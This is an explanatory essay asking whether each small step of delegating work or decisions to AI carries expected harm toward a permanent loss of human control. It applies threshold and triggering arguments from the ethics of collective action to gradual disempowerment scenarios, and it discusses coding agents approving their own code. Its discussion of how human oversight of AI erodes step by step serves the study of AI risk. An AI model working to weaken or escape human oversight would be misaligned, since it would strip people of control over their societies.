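# Does each step of delegation to AI carry a share of the risk of catastrophe?

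## The claim that no single step of delegation does harm

Companies, governments and individuals now let artificial intelligence (AI) systems do much of the work, and make some of the decisions, that humans used to handle. They mostly do so a little at a time, and can usually give a decent reason for each change. Some researchers fear that a long run of such changes could leave people permanently unable to steer their own societies. A common claim is that, even if this could happen, no single change does harm because each is so small. The triggering argument against this claim is that any change may be the one that sets off the catastrophe, so each carries expected harm.

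### Delegation steps and catastrophe

A *delegation step* is one decision to let an AI system do or decide something that people used to do or decide, or to remove a human check on the system. Steps vary widely in size. A programmer lets a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code largely by itself, merge its changes into a program without anyone reading them first. A lending firm drops the rule that an employee must sign off on each loan its software approves. A ministry lets a system decide which households receive a benefit. The programmer can reverse her decision the same afternoon, but the ministry might need years because it would have to hire and train officials again.

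The pace of delegation is easiest to see in software development, which leaves good records. On GitHub, the largest platform for storing and sharing code, a change normally arrives as a "pull request", a proposal that somebody reviews before the change enters the program. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reported that AI agents started more than 40 percent of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March.

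People have begun to delegate code review to AI as well. PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building AI models, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes that its maintainers propose, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). The tool follows a system at Meta that merges low-risk changes automatically after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders described in Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026), 47 percent said that their organisations rely on agents to review the code those same agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figure may be too high.

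None of this is a catastrophe, which here means a permanent loss of people's ability to steer their societies, or an outcome as bad. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a more exact account of "steer". It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and treats that ability as a matter of degree. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it, so dependence on AI or a temporary delegation does not qualify.

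*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a looser definition, describing the loss of human agency partly as humans "delegating key decisions to AI systems". On that wording, delegation is already part of the loss, so a single step would count as harm by definition.

### How small steps could end in disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how many modest steps could lead to a catastrophe in this sense. They begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other is that the systems have always needed people to run. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for people may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy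 to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

The state is their clearest case. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and productive. An army that recruits from the population may refuse to fire on it, and even a dictator needs people to staff the security services. States that draw their income from oil or a similar source, which political scientists call "rentier states", already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that got its revenue from taxing AI companies and policed its streets with machines would need its citizens less than any rentier state does now.

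Similar reasoning applies to the economy. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because somebody needs their labour. If AI does the work instead, wages disappear, and production gradually stops responding to what ordinary people want. In culture, an idea that ruined its human followers used to decline along with them. AI systems that create and pass on ideas among themselves would remove that limit.

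This result can happen without anyone wanting it or any AI system plotting for it. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar process, in which people lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". It adds that people lose the skills they would need to take the work back, while switching the systems off becomes more disruptive.

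An obvious objection is that one part of society could hold another in check. The state could, for example, tax AI profits and pay every citizen an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would only move the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies enriched by automation could also spend money to shape law and public opinion in favour of more automation. The outcomes range from people staying prosperous but having less and less say, to people being unable to secure even food and energy against competitors who use those resources more efficiently. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible".

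This argument rests on incentives, and its historical support is indirect, because rentier states still have human soldiers and clerks. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, objects that they openly or tacitly assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But the dispute about single steps arises even if the scenario is unlikely, provided one grants that a long sequence of steps has some real chance of ending this way.

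### The no-harm claim as an argument

A person can grant that much and still hold that no single step of delegation to AI is harmful. This is the *no-harm claim*, and the reasoning behind it is short:

1. Each delegation step changes almost nothing about how far people can steer their societies.
2. An act that changes almost nothing does no harm.
3. So no delegation step does harm.

The claim is about each step taken separately, so it is consistent with the view that the sequence as a whole may be ruinous. Here, a step does "harm" if things go worse when someone takes it than they would if that person did not and everyone else acted as before.

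There is a good case for the premise that each step changes almost nothing. If PyTorch's maintainers went back to approving every change themselves, it is hard to name anyone whose chances of political or economic influence would improve. Some evidence also points to a general drift to which single decisions add nothing visible. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers across 103 software projects before and after the projects began to use agents. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers whose projects had no agent activity, and Awan attributes the change to wider trends in the profession. A project that had kept agents out would probably have seen its reviews become more permissive anyway. However, this finding concerns reviewing habits, which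 are very different from control over a society.

The weaker premise is that an act that contributes almost nothing does no harm. Philosophers were already criticizing it half a century ago, in work that was not about AI.

### Bandits and torturers

Jonathan Glover gave the best-known early example in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a plate of a hundred baked beans. Each bandit eats one plate of beans, and so plainly harms somebody. The following week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but the loss of a single bean is too small for anyone to notice, so the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

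On both occasions, each bandit has eaten a hundred beans and the villagers have lost ten thousand in all. Glover concluded that the harm each bandit does should count as a fraction of the whole, not as zero. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on his paper, calls this the Principle of Divisibility and calculates each bandit's share as one villager's lunch. The notes also describe what Glover called a "size illusion". A donor thinks, correctly, that her gift will not make a significant difference to a famine. She then concludes that it will not make a significant difference to anyone, which is false if it saves one life. Somebody who reasons that one automated loan desk will not decide the future of humanity, and therefore harms nobody, may be making the same mistake.

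Derek Parfit took the puzzle further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on what he called mistakes in moral mathematics. In his "Bad Old Days" case, a thousand torturers each have their own victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No victim can feel the effect of any one turn, but by the end of the day each is in severe pain. In the "Harmless Torturers" case, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims end the day in the same pain, but no torturer has made any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thinks it obvious that the torturers act just as wrongly in this case.

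Parfit is arguing against the belief that an act's effects on other people cannot make it wrong if none of them could ever notice a difference. This belief is close to the no-harm claim, but it concerns wrongness rather than harm. The difference matters because Parfit offers two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. In the first, pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer inflicts a thousand tiny harms that add up to a great one. In the second, each torturer acts wrongly because he knowingly joins a group that together causes great suffering, even if he harms no one himself. Parfit believed that imperceptible harms exist, but he preferred the group explanation because fewer people would dispute it. A defender of the no-harm claim could accept that explanation and agree that it is wrong to join in a ruinous sequence of delegation, while still insisting that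 no step in it does harm.

The outcome of delegation is also less certain than in either story. The bandits know that the plates will be empty, and the torturers know that the victims will suffer. They also know how much each of them contributes, because every bean and every turn of the switch counts the same. Nobody knows whether delegation to AI will end in catastrophe, or whether human control runs down a little with every step, as the beans do. Control might instead hold for a long time and then fail. In that case, dividing the total harm by the number of steps would give a figure for each step, but Kagan (2011) points out in *Do I Make a Difference?* that a person's share of a bad result has no particular connection with the difference that person's own act made.

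### Expected harm and thresholds

The harm an act might cause can matter even when the act will probably cause none. The usual way to account for this is to calculate the act's *expected harm*, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a landlord skips the yearly check on a boiler, and this adds a 1 in 100 chance of a leak that does £2,000 of damage and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire that does £500,000 of damage. The leak contributes £20 to the expected harm and the fire £50, for a total of £70. Skipping the check does no damage about 99 times in 100, but over a very large number of boilers the damage would average £70 per boiler per year.

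Applying this to a sequence of small acts requires knowing how small acts could have a large effect. Two stories about fishing illustrate different ways this can happen. In Parfit's, many fishermen share a lake, and each who takes as much as he can does a little damage, lowering every other fisherman's catch by a trivial amount. They think such trivial effects do not matter, and after a few seasons they cannot feed their children. Kagan describes a village whose lake can replace the fish it loses, up to a point. One extra fish makes no difference to the stock's ability to recover, but if several dozen villagers each take one, the population crashes.

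Suppose the crash comes with the fortieth extra fish. The first thirty-nine do no damage, the fortieth ruins the village, and any after that add no further harm. Forty is then a *threshold*, the number of steps needed to make the outcome worse. A villager who does not know where the threshold lies, or how many fish the others have taken, can be fairly confident that his own fish will make no difference, but he cannot rule out that it is the fortieth. The expected harm of taking it is the chance that it is the fortieth multiplied by what the village would lose.

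Whether delegation to AI has a threshold of this kind is an open question. If it does, saying that a step does "almost nothing" could mean that it has a tiny effect that is certain to occur, like the loss of one bean, or that it has a tiny chance of an enormous effect. Parfit thought the tiny chance was harder to dismiss. He found it plausible, though he disagreed, to say that an imperceptible benefit is not a benefit, but he did not find it plausible to say that a very small chance is not a chance.

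## The triggering argument and its arithmetic

Philosophers worked out how a tiny chance of great harm counts against an act largely in debates about eating chicken. In *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism*, Singer (1980) answered critics of his earlier book *Animal Liberation*, in which he had assumed that anyone who gives up meat lowers the demand for it and so reduces the number of animals farmers breed. His critics replied that the loss of one customer among millions is too small to have that effect. One of them, Peter Wenz, pointed out that there are thresholds below which a change in demand does not affect price, profit or production.

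Singer conceded this but argued that the thresholds helped his case. If one lost customer has no effect, but the loss of a great many would shrink the industry, then there must be points in between where one more vegetarian makes a difference. Suppose that only one new vegetarian in 10,000 takes demand across a threshold, but that this one saves 100,000 birds. To Singer, a utilitarian who judges acts by their likely effects on pleasure and suffering, a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 birds is as good as the certainty of saving ten. He added that the reason to give up chicken keeps its full strength provided the person has no idea whether her own decision is the one that crosses the threshold.

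Norcross (2004), in *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, used the same reasoning against an excuse for eating factory-farmed meat. The meat-eater agrees that factory farming is cruel, but thinks that the industry is far too large to respond to one person, so he may as well keep eating meat. Norcross imagines 250 million Americans who each eat 25 chickens a year, and an industry that breeds 250,000 fewer chickens a year for every 10,000 people who stop, but doesn't respond to smaller numbers. Each person who stops has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing such a group, so the expected reduction is 250,000 / 10,000 = 25 chickens a year, the same number that one person eats. If the industry responded only to groups of 100,000, the chance would be ten times smaller and the effect ten times larger, so the expected reduction would still be 25.

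Norcross compares the meat-eater to an airline that knowingly flies a plane for a week without working emergency exits, oxygen masks or lifejackets. The chance that passengers will need them in that week is far below 1 in 10,000, but people would still be outraged. He also thinks a new vegetarian who does not complete a group of 10,000 still helps, because vegetarians then reach the next threshold sooner.

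### Kagan's butcher

Kagan gives the fullest version of the argument in the paper that contains the fishing village. His main example is a butcher who receives chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate only after he has sold 25. Selling the seventh, thirteenth or twenty-third chicken changes nothing, but selling the twenty-fifth leads him to place an order, and another 25 chickens live and die on a factory farm.

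Kagan asks the reader to imagine a light over the counter that is usually green, turns yellow after the twenty-fourth sale and flashes red at the twenty-fifth. A customer who buys under a green light causes no suffering, while one who buys under a yellow light causes the suffering of 25 birds. Real shops have no such light, so a customer who knows nothing about the day's sales can only assume a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds. The expected number of deaths per purchase is therefore 1/25 × 25 = 1, although no single purchase causes exactly one death.

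The expected number of deaths per purchase is about one whatever the size of the butcher's order. If he regularly ordered more chickens than he sold, he would have to throw some away, and if he ordered fewer, he would run out. His order must therefore roughly match the number of sales that prompts it. If he orders T chickens after every T sales, each customer has about a 1 in T chance of causing about T deaths, so the customer can work out the expected number without knowing T. Kagan later corrects one detail. A purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is a multiple of 25, regardless of who buys the twenty-fifth chicken, but the chance is still 1 in 25.

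He also gives the argument in a general form. Suppose that *n* people each perform an act of the same kind and that one of these acts triggers a total harm *B*. The acts also do some good, *g* in total, and each contributes an equal part of it. Someone who performs the act has a 1 in *n* chance of triggering the harm and gets the good either way, so the net expected value of the act is:

(1/n) × (g/n − B) + ((n − 1)/n) × (g/n) = (g − B)/n

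Kagan himself writes the result as g/n + B/n because he enters *B* as a negative number. He then says that *B* is greater than *g*, which makes sense only if *B* is the size of the harm and so positive. Writing *B* as a positive number throughout, as above, avoids the confusion.

In the butcher's case, *n* is 25 and *B* is the suffering of 25 chickens. Suppose the pleasure of eating a chicken makes up for a tenth of what the bird suffers, so *g* is 2.5. Each purchase then has a net expected value of (2.5 − 25)/25, or −0.9 of a chicken's suffering. If the crates held 250 birds, *n*, *B* and *g* would all be ten times larger and the result would be the same. More generally, the number of people taking part can change the size of the result but not its sign. If their acts together cause more harm than good, each act, given an equal chance of being the trigger, has a negative expected value.

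### The argument applied to delegation

Kagan calls cases like the butcher's, which have at least one threshold, *triggering cases*. Hedden notes in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that philosophers who rely on this reasoning make two claims: that the act in a triggering case has a lower expected value than refraining from it, and that all problems in which many small acts add up to a bad result are triggering cases. Applying the argument to AI requires only the narrower assumption that delegation is a triggering case.

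The *triggering argument* about delegation then runs as follows:

1. Somewhere in the sequence of delegation steps there is a threshold at which people permanently lose the ability to steer their societies.
2. Nobody knows where it is.
3. Each step may be the one that reaches it.
4. The expected harm of an act counts against it.
5. So something counts against every delegation step, namely the chance that it reaches the threshold multiplied by the harm of the catastrophe.

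Whether a threshold exists is an empirical question. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people who have delegated a great deal may still have other ways of doing the work, institutions that can change the arrangement, and the right to overrule the systems. A cautious version of the argument therefore claims only some chance of a threshold, which makes the expected harm smaller but not zero.

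The claim that nobody knows the threshold's location is also empirical, and it is easier to accept. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of "key thresholds or tipping points" among the basic research questions that still need answers. If they do not know, a company deciding whether to automate its loan desk probably doesn't either.

Uncertainty about where the threshold lies does not imply that each step might reach it. Someone can be very unsure how much delegation a society can survive and still be confident that letting a program sort the office mail will not exceed the limit. To show that every step has some chance of reaching the threshold, one has to show that this uncertainty extends to every step. That is also an empirical matter, because it depends on what evidence people have about each step.

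The claim that expected harm counts against an act is a moral one. Kagan assumes it, though he admits in a note that most of the acts it counts against will turn out well. Most customers, for example, cause no extra deaths. For this reason he writes only that such acts "should not be done" and avoids calling them wrong or forbidden. People who are not utilitarians can also accept the claim, because it requires only that an act's effects on welfare be a reason for or against it, which other reasons may outweigh. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, a critique of the reasoning in Singer, Norcross and Kagan, observes that most theories based on duties and rights treat effects on welfare this way.

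### The average share of a step

The argument so far gives no figure for the expected harm of a step. To calculate one, let the steps be numbered from 1 to *N*, and let *p(k)* be the probability that step *k* is the one that reaches the threshold. Let *P* be the probability that the whole sequence ends in catastrophe, and *H* the harm if it does.

If the threshold is reached at all, exactly one step reaches it. The possibilities "step 1 reaches it", "step 2 reaches it" and so on therefore never overlap, and together they cover every way in which the sequence could end in catastrophe. This means that their probabilities add up to the total:

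p(1) + p(2) + … + p(N) = P

The expected harm of step *k* is *p(k) × H*. Adding up the expected harm of all the steps gives *P × H*, and dividing by the number of steps gives the average:

average expected harm per step = P × H / N

Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, that the harm is equal to the loss of 8 billion lives, and that the sequence has 1,000 steps. The whole sequence then carries 800 million expected deaths. The average step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the one that reaches the threshold, so it carries 800,000 expected deaths (8 billion divided by 10,000). This is not a prediction that anybody will die because of a particular step.

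The 10 percent is illustrative, but it is within the range of researchers' estimates. Depending on the question's wording, 41 to 51 percent of the researchers who responded to the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave more than a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 10 percent chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, if AI progresses rapidly. If progress is slow, the figure is 2 percent.

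Neither survey isolates the risk from gradual delegation. Misuse of AI or a sudden seizure of power by an AI system could also lead to such an outcome, so the risk from delegation should be lower than the total. If it is 1 percent, the average step in the example accounts for 80,000 expected deaths.

The figure of 8 billion lives is open to more dispute. It treats a permanent loss of control as equal in badness to the death of everyone now alive. The survey of AI researchers offers some precedent, because it groups extinction and severe disempowerment in one question. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows that people could lose their influence for good and still be alive and materially well off. Someone who thinks this would be a tenth as bad as everyone dying would divide every figure by ten. Someone who also counts the people who would have lived in later centuries will want a much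 larger *H*. These changes alter the size of the average share, but not how the shares add up.

The formula leaves out the benefits of delegation, which Kagan's *g* would cover. If the whole sequence brings benefits worth *G*, the average net value of a step is *(G − P × H)/N*. As with the chickens, the number of steps doesn't affect whether this is positive or negative.

### Finer steps

The average share depends on how many steps there are. The table keeps the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and the harm at 8 billion lives, and changes only the number of steps.

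| Number of steps | Average chance that a step reaches the threshold | Average expected deaths per step | Expected deaths for the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 800 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 800 | 800 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 800 million |

Delegation differs from buying chicken in this respect. A butcher with more customers orders more crates, so the expected result of a purchase stays at one death however many people shop there. Norcross could likewise assume that if it takes more people to change the industry, the change is also larger. There is no reason to expect this of a loss of human control. People lose no more if it takes a million steps to lose control than if it takes a thousand, so the same loss is divided among more steps.

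Dividing a step into smaller ones does not reduce the total risk. For example, a ministry might let an AI system decide who receives a benefit in all ten of a country's regions. If this is an average step in the sequence of 1,000, it carries 800,000 expected deaths. If the ministry instead hands over one region at a time, with the same result at the end, it takes ten steps that carry an average of 80,000 each. The total is unchanged, although each official who signs for one region can point to a smaller number.

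How people divide up their acts can thus make a harm easier or harder to see. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, discusses a similar problem with carbon emissions. A short pleasure drive may emit so little that nobody could identify any harm from it. But Spiekermann thinks we should judge the whole year's driving in any case, because the climate responds to total emissions. By the same reasoning, a company that takes 50 average steps out of the 1,000 should consider the 40 million expected deaths from all 50, and not only the 800,000 from the step it is currently deciding on.

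This is less helpful when a great many people act once each. Spiekermann finds such cases much harder, at least where no single act has a noticeable effect, because no one has a larger pattern of behaviour to criticise. Under the triggering argument, each person still has a share. If a billion people take one step each, the average share is 0.8 of a life, which is a serious harm to set against an hour's saved work. With a trillion steps, the average share would be 0.0008 of a life, and the convenience of a step might well outweigh it, although the shares would still add up to 800 million lives.

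A sequence can also have more steps because people have delegated more, rather than divided the same changes more finely. The chance of catastrophe will then probably rise, since society has moved closer to whatever threshold exists. If going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 raises the chance from 10 to 30 percent, the average share per step rises from 800,000 expected deaths to 1.2 million.

The arithmetic fails only if the number of steps is infinite. Hedden describes infinitely many people who each have a switch. If only finitely many flip their switches, everyone spends eternity in heaven, and if infinitely many do, everyone spends it in hell. One more flip cannot make a finite number of flips infinite, so each person can be certain that her own flip makes no difference. Hedden concludes that expected value cannot explain what is wrong with flipping a switch here. But he thinks people have no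 firm view about such a strange case, and no actual society could take infinitely many steps.

### Several thresholds

Control could also be lost in stages, each with its own threshold. People might lose their influence over the economy, then over the armed forces and finally over the state. Kagan considers this possibility for his own examples. If several acts each trigger part of the harm, each trigger does less damage, but any given act is more likely to be a trigger.

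Suppose that control is lost in four stages, each as bad as the loss of 2 billion lives, and that the chance of reaching each stage is 10 percent. Each stage contributes 200 million expected deaths, and the total is again 800 million. If the chances are instead 20, 10, 5 and 5 percent, the stages contribute 400, 200, 100 and 100 million. The total is still 800 million, and the average over 1,000 steps is still 800,000. Having several thresholds changes the average only if it changes the expected harm of the whole sequence.

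A more general argument covers any number of thresholds. Budolfson quotes it from work that Allan Gibbard wrote in 1971 about "gas cheats", people who put a gas system under strain by not cooperating with everyone else. Gibbard pointed out that the effect of all the cheats together is the sum of the effect of one cheat when there are no others, the effect of adding a second, and so on up to the last. For delegation, if *h(k)* is the harm after *k* steps, then:

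h(N) − h(0) = [h(1) − h(0)] + [h(2) − h(1)] + … + [h(N) − h(N − 1)]

Every term between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The equation holds whether the harm comes all at once or in a thousand stages, and even if some steps make things better. Gibbard inferred that if the total effect is calamitous, at least one cheat's effect must be bad. This assumes that one can compare each outcome with the one before it and measure the difference.

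### What a given step carries

Gibbard then divided the likely effect of a large number of acts of cheating by that number, and treated the result as the expected effect of one. Budolfson thinks that Singer, Norcross and Kagan all rely on a similar inference. They start from the *average harm*, which is the total harm of all the acts divided by their number, and conclude that any one act has the same expected harm. The total cannot establish this, because the acts could have very unequal shares of it.

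For example, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe could be spread evenly over 1,000 steps, so that each carries 800,000 expected deaths. Or one step could carry the entire 10 percent, and with it all 800 million expected deaths, while the other 999 carry none. That step might be the one in which a government lets AI systems command its army without human approval. The average is 800,000 expected deaths per step in both cases.

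The argument depends on what people know, as the philosophers who developed it recognized. Singer made it a condition that the new vegetarian has no idea whether her decision crosses the threshold. Norcross made an exception for the case where it is certain that fewer than 10,000 people will ever give up chicken. Kagan imagines a group, the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption, that phones a customer with reliable figures for the day's sales and the size of the butcher's orders. If these show that her purchase will not affect the order, its expected harm is zero, and Kagan accepts that his argument then gives her no reason not to buy. Hedden makes the general point that the probabilities in an expected value depend on the person's evidence.

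Giving each of the butcher's ordinary customers an equal chance is reasonable because nothing distinguishes one purchase from another. Delegation steps do differ, and treating them all as average can give absurd results. If the sequence consisted only of the 110 million pull requests from coding agents that Rojas reported, and the chance of catastrophe were still 10 percent, the average pull request would carry about seven expected deaths. Many pull requests only correct a spelling mistake or update a version number, and nobody would think accepting one is as bad as killing seven people.

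If the total chance of catastrophe is above zero, it does rule out the opposite extreme, in which no step carries any risk. At least one step must carry at least the average. In the sequence of 1,000 steps, somebody therefore takes a step with an expected harm of 800,000 deaths or more, although the formula does not show which step.

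## Whether the argument needs a sharp threshold

The arithmetic so far assumes that at least one step makes things worse than they were one step earlier. This seems hard to deny if a society is far worse off after 1,000 steps, but some philosophers think that a long series of acts can end in disaster even though no single act makes the outcome worse. If delegation is like that, it has no threshold, and the triggering argument seems to give nobody a reason to hesitate.

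### A thousand switches

Kagan takes this possibility seriously because his formula would then favour every act. An act with no chance of triggering the harm still contributes its share of the good, *g/n*, so its expected value is positive. His test case is a version of Parfit's torturers with one victim. A thousand people each control one switch on a machine. The victim feels nothing when every switch is off and is in agony when all thousand are on. Each switch adds so little current that he can never tell when a single one is flipped.

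Kagan argues that this description contradicts itself. Suppose somebody asks the victim whether he is in pain. With no switches on, he says no. If one switch makes no difference to what he feels, he must give the same answer with one switch on, with two, and so on up to a thousand. But with a thousand on, he is in agony and says yes. So his answer must change between two neighbouring states, and Kagan infers that those states feel different.

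The difference between neighbouring states may be slight, and Kagan doesn't expect the victim to jump from a confident "no" to a confident "yes". If asked a hundred times in each state, the victim might report mild discomfort ten times in one and eleven times in the next. He might also miss the difference when he compares two neighbouring states directly, but find it when he compares each with a third. State 66 may feel like state 0, while state 67 does not. Kagan concludes that every problem of this kind is a triggering case.

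Arntzenius and McCarthy had already published a more careful version in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), a response to Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). Quinn describes a man wearing a device that sends current through his body. Its settings run from 0 to 1,000, and each increase is too small to feel. Quinn argued that standard theories of rationality could lead the man to end up torturing himself, as anyone could foresee.

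As Hedden describes their argument, Arntzenius and McCarthy imagine giving the patient unlimited time with the machine. She tries every setting many times, even infinitely many, and each time writes down her best description of the pain in whatever words she likes. A single answer might depend on her mood, but the full record shows how she is disposed to describe each setting. The records for the lowest and highest settings plainly differ, so the records for some pair of neighbouring settings must differ at least slightly.

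### Nefsky's objections

One of Julia Nefsky's objections to Kagan, in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), is that his reductio treats an old, unsolved paradox as if it were a simple proof. In the *sorites paradox*, one grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so no amount of sand is a heap. Everyone rejects the conclusion, but many people also refuse to say that some exact number of grains makes a heap. The same reasoning would show that a man can go bald by losing one particular hair. According to Barnett's *No Free Lunch* (2018), Nefsky thinks that an argument that runs directly from "no switch makes the pain worse" to an absurd result has the same weakness.

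Kagan says in a note that he is not trying to solve the sorites paradox. He accepts that there may be no single grain that turns a non-heap into a heap, and claims only that some grain must make a perceptible difference. His evidence that the same is true of pain is that the victim's answers change.

Nefsky doubts that these answers reliably reflect what the victim feels, because they might also be affected by something he does not feel, such as damage to his tissues. She compares him to a device that registers voltage only in whole kilovolts, while somebody raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time. Close to one kilovolt, a mechanical or environmental disturbance could change the reading at any moment, so it would be a mistake to attribute the change to whichever increase came last. The victim's answer might likewise change at switch 413 even though that switch did nothing to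 his pain.

Spiekermann agrees with Nefsky. He imagines a victim who says he is not in pain, then one step later says he is, while also saying that the two states feel just the same. Spiekermann sees no mistake in this. A long row of colour patches can run from green to orange even though people cannot distinguish each patch from the next. If "feels the same as" works like this, each state can feel the same as its neighbour while the first and last feel entirely different.

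Nefsky points out that even if two neighbouring states do feel different, it does not follow that the later one feels worse. Hedden makes a similar point with paintings, since two can look different and be equally beautiful.

She also describes a case that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. Two impoverished communities have an equal claim to a large supply of clean water, and an international committee must divide it. A fair division gives each community about half. Nefsky says that moving a few drops from one community's share to the other's does not make the division less fair, because fairness here is not very precise. But if the committee kept moving drops in the same direction, one community would eventually get everything. Kagan's questions about pain don't help here because there is no victim whose answers could change.

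Nefsky extends the point to Kagan's fishing village. Perhaps no particular fish triggers the crash, because there is no sharp line between a stock that can replenish itself and one that can't. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) thinks Nefsky has found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but has not shown that his conclusion is false.

### Graded harm and free lunches

In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, a blog post about Nefsky's paper, Chappell (2013) defends the conclusion differently. He thinks that vagueness belongs to the words people use, not to the things that matter. "A healthy stock" is a vague description, but no fish will have an indeterminate number of offspring. Once the stock is low enough for people to hesitate over calling it healthy, each fish taken, or every few fish, does a little more harm to its prospects.

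Chappell replies to the voltage example that the last increase may not be the one that mattered. Given the disturbances when the reading changed, there was some lowest voltage at which it would have changed. One particular increase, perhaps an earlier one, raised the voltage to that level.

The division of water is a harder case for Chappell. He doubts that fairness matters for its own sake, but suggests that every drop away from an equal split could make the division very slightly less fair. A commenter on the post replied that only rough equality matters, and that moral properties could be vague even if the underlying physical facts are precise. Chappell admits that he has no conclusive argument.

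Barnett looks for an argument that does not go through a series one step at a time. He uses another of Parfit's examples, in which thousands of people each have a pint of water they could share among thousands of thirsty travellers. Each pint shared would give every traveller one more drop. Barnett attacks the claim that a drop more or less cannot change how much a thirsty person suffers.

Suppose that this claim is true, and that 10,000 thirsty travellers come to a staircase with 10,000 steps. The canteen on the first step holds one drop, the one on the second holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. One traveller stands on each step. Before they drink, the traveller at the bottom suggests that she go to the top while everyone else moves down a step. Each of the others would lose one drop, which supposedly makes no difference, and she would gain almost a pint, so total suffering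 should fall. But there would still be one traveller for every canteen, and if they all suffer from thirst in the same way, total suffering would stay the same. Barnett concludes that a single drop can make a difference.

Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, show that the problem is worse than Barnett realised. Their example has three people, and they assume for simplicity that one drop never affects a person's suffering but two drops do. The table shows how many drops each person gets.

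| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Carla | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Alice and Bob each have one drop less in outcome 2 than in outcome 1, which makes no difference, and Carla has two more. Outcome 2 therefore contains less suffering than outcome 1. By the same reasoning, outcome 3 contains less than outcome 2, and outcome 1 contains less than outcome 3. The outcomes would then form a circle, each containing less suffering than the one before, which seems impossible.

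One could avoid the circle by saying that a group may suffer more even if none of its members does. Carlson and colleagues don't dismiss this, but they offer another case that doesn't depend on it. Suppose that 100 drops is the smallest amount that ever makes a difference, and that Dee and Ed have 500 drops each. If Dee gets 100 more and Ed gets 99 fewer, Dee suffers less and Ed suffers as before. If Ed then gets 100 more and Dee gets 99 fewer, Ed suffers less and Dee suffers as before. Both changes are improvements, but together they leave Dee and Ed with only one extra drop each. Someone who thinks that a drop makes no difference can hardly accept that giving one drop to each of two people does. A similar case works if the smallest amount is vague, somewhere between 90 and 110 drops.

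Barnett infers that if one person keeps her pint, the travellers will suffer more. Carlson and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow, because the arguments show only that there is a threshold somewhere between no water and a full pint, and a particular contribution may not reach it. That is still enough for the triggering argument, which requires only that some act might reach the threshold.

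### Exactly as good as

Hedden has an argument that would also cover Nefsky's division of water. If one parcel is exactly as heavy as a second, and the second is exactly as heavy as a third, then the first is exactly as heavy as the third. Logicians call a relation that carries over in this way *transitive*. Hedden thinks every relation of the form "exactly as … as" is transitive, including "exactly as painful as", "exactly as fair as" and "exactly as good as". If each outcome in a series were exactly as good as the one before it, the last would be exactly as good as the first. So if the last is worse than the first, at least one outcome is not exactly as good as the one before it.

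Hedden denies that his argument dismisses the sorites paradox. The paradox is troubling because it is so plausible that one switch cannot turn a state that is not painful into one that is. It is much less plausible that each state is *exactly* as painful as the one before, once we distinguish that claim from the claim that it is *almost* exactly as painful. Hedden's argument concerns how painful each state is, so he does not have to say where "painful" begins.

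He also rejects the idea that a difference in pain must be detectable to count. Two things can differ in temperature even if a thermometer gives the same reading for both. And some animals may feel mild and severe pain without being able to judge which is which. It would be strange to conclude that the difference doesn't matter for them.

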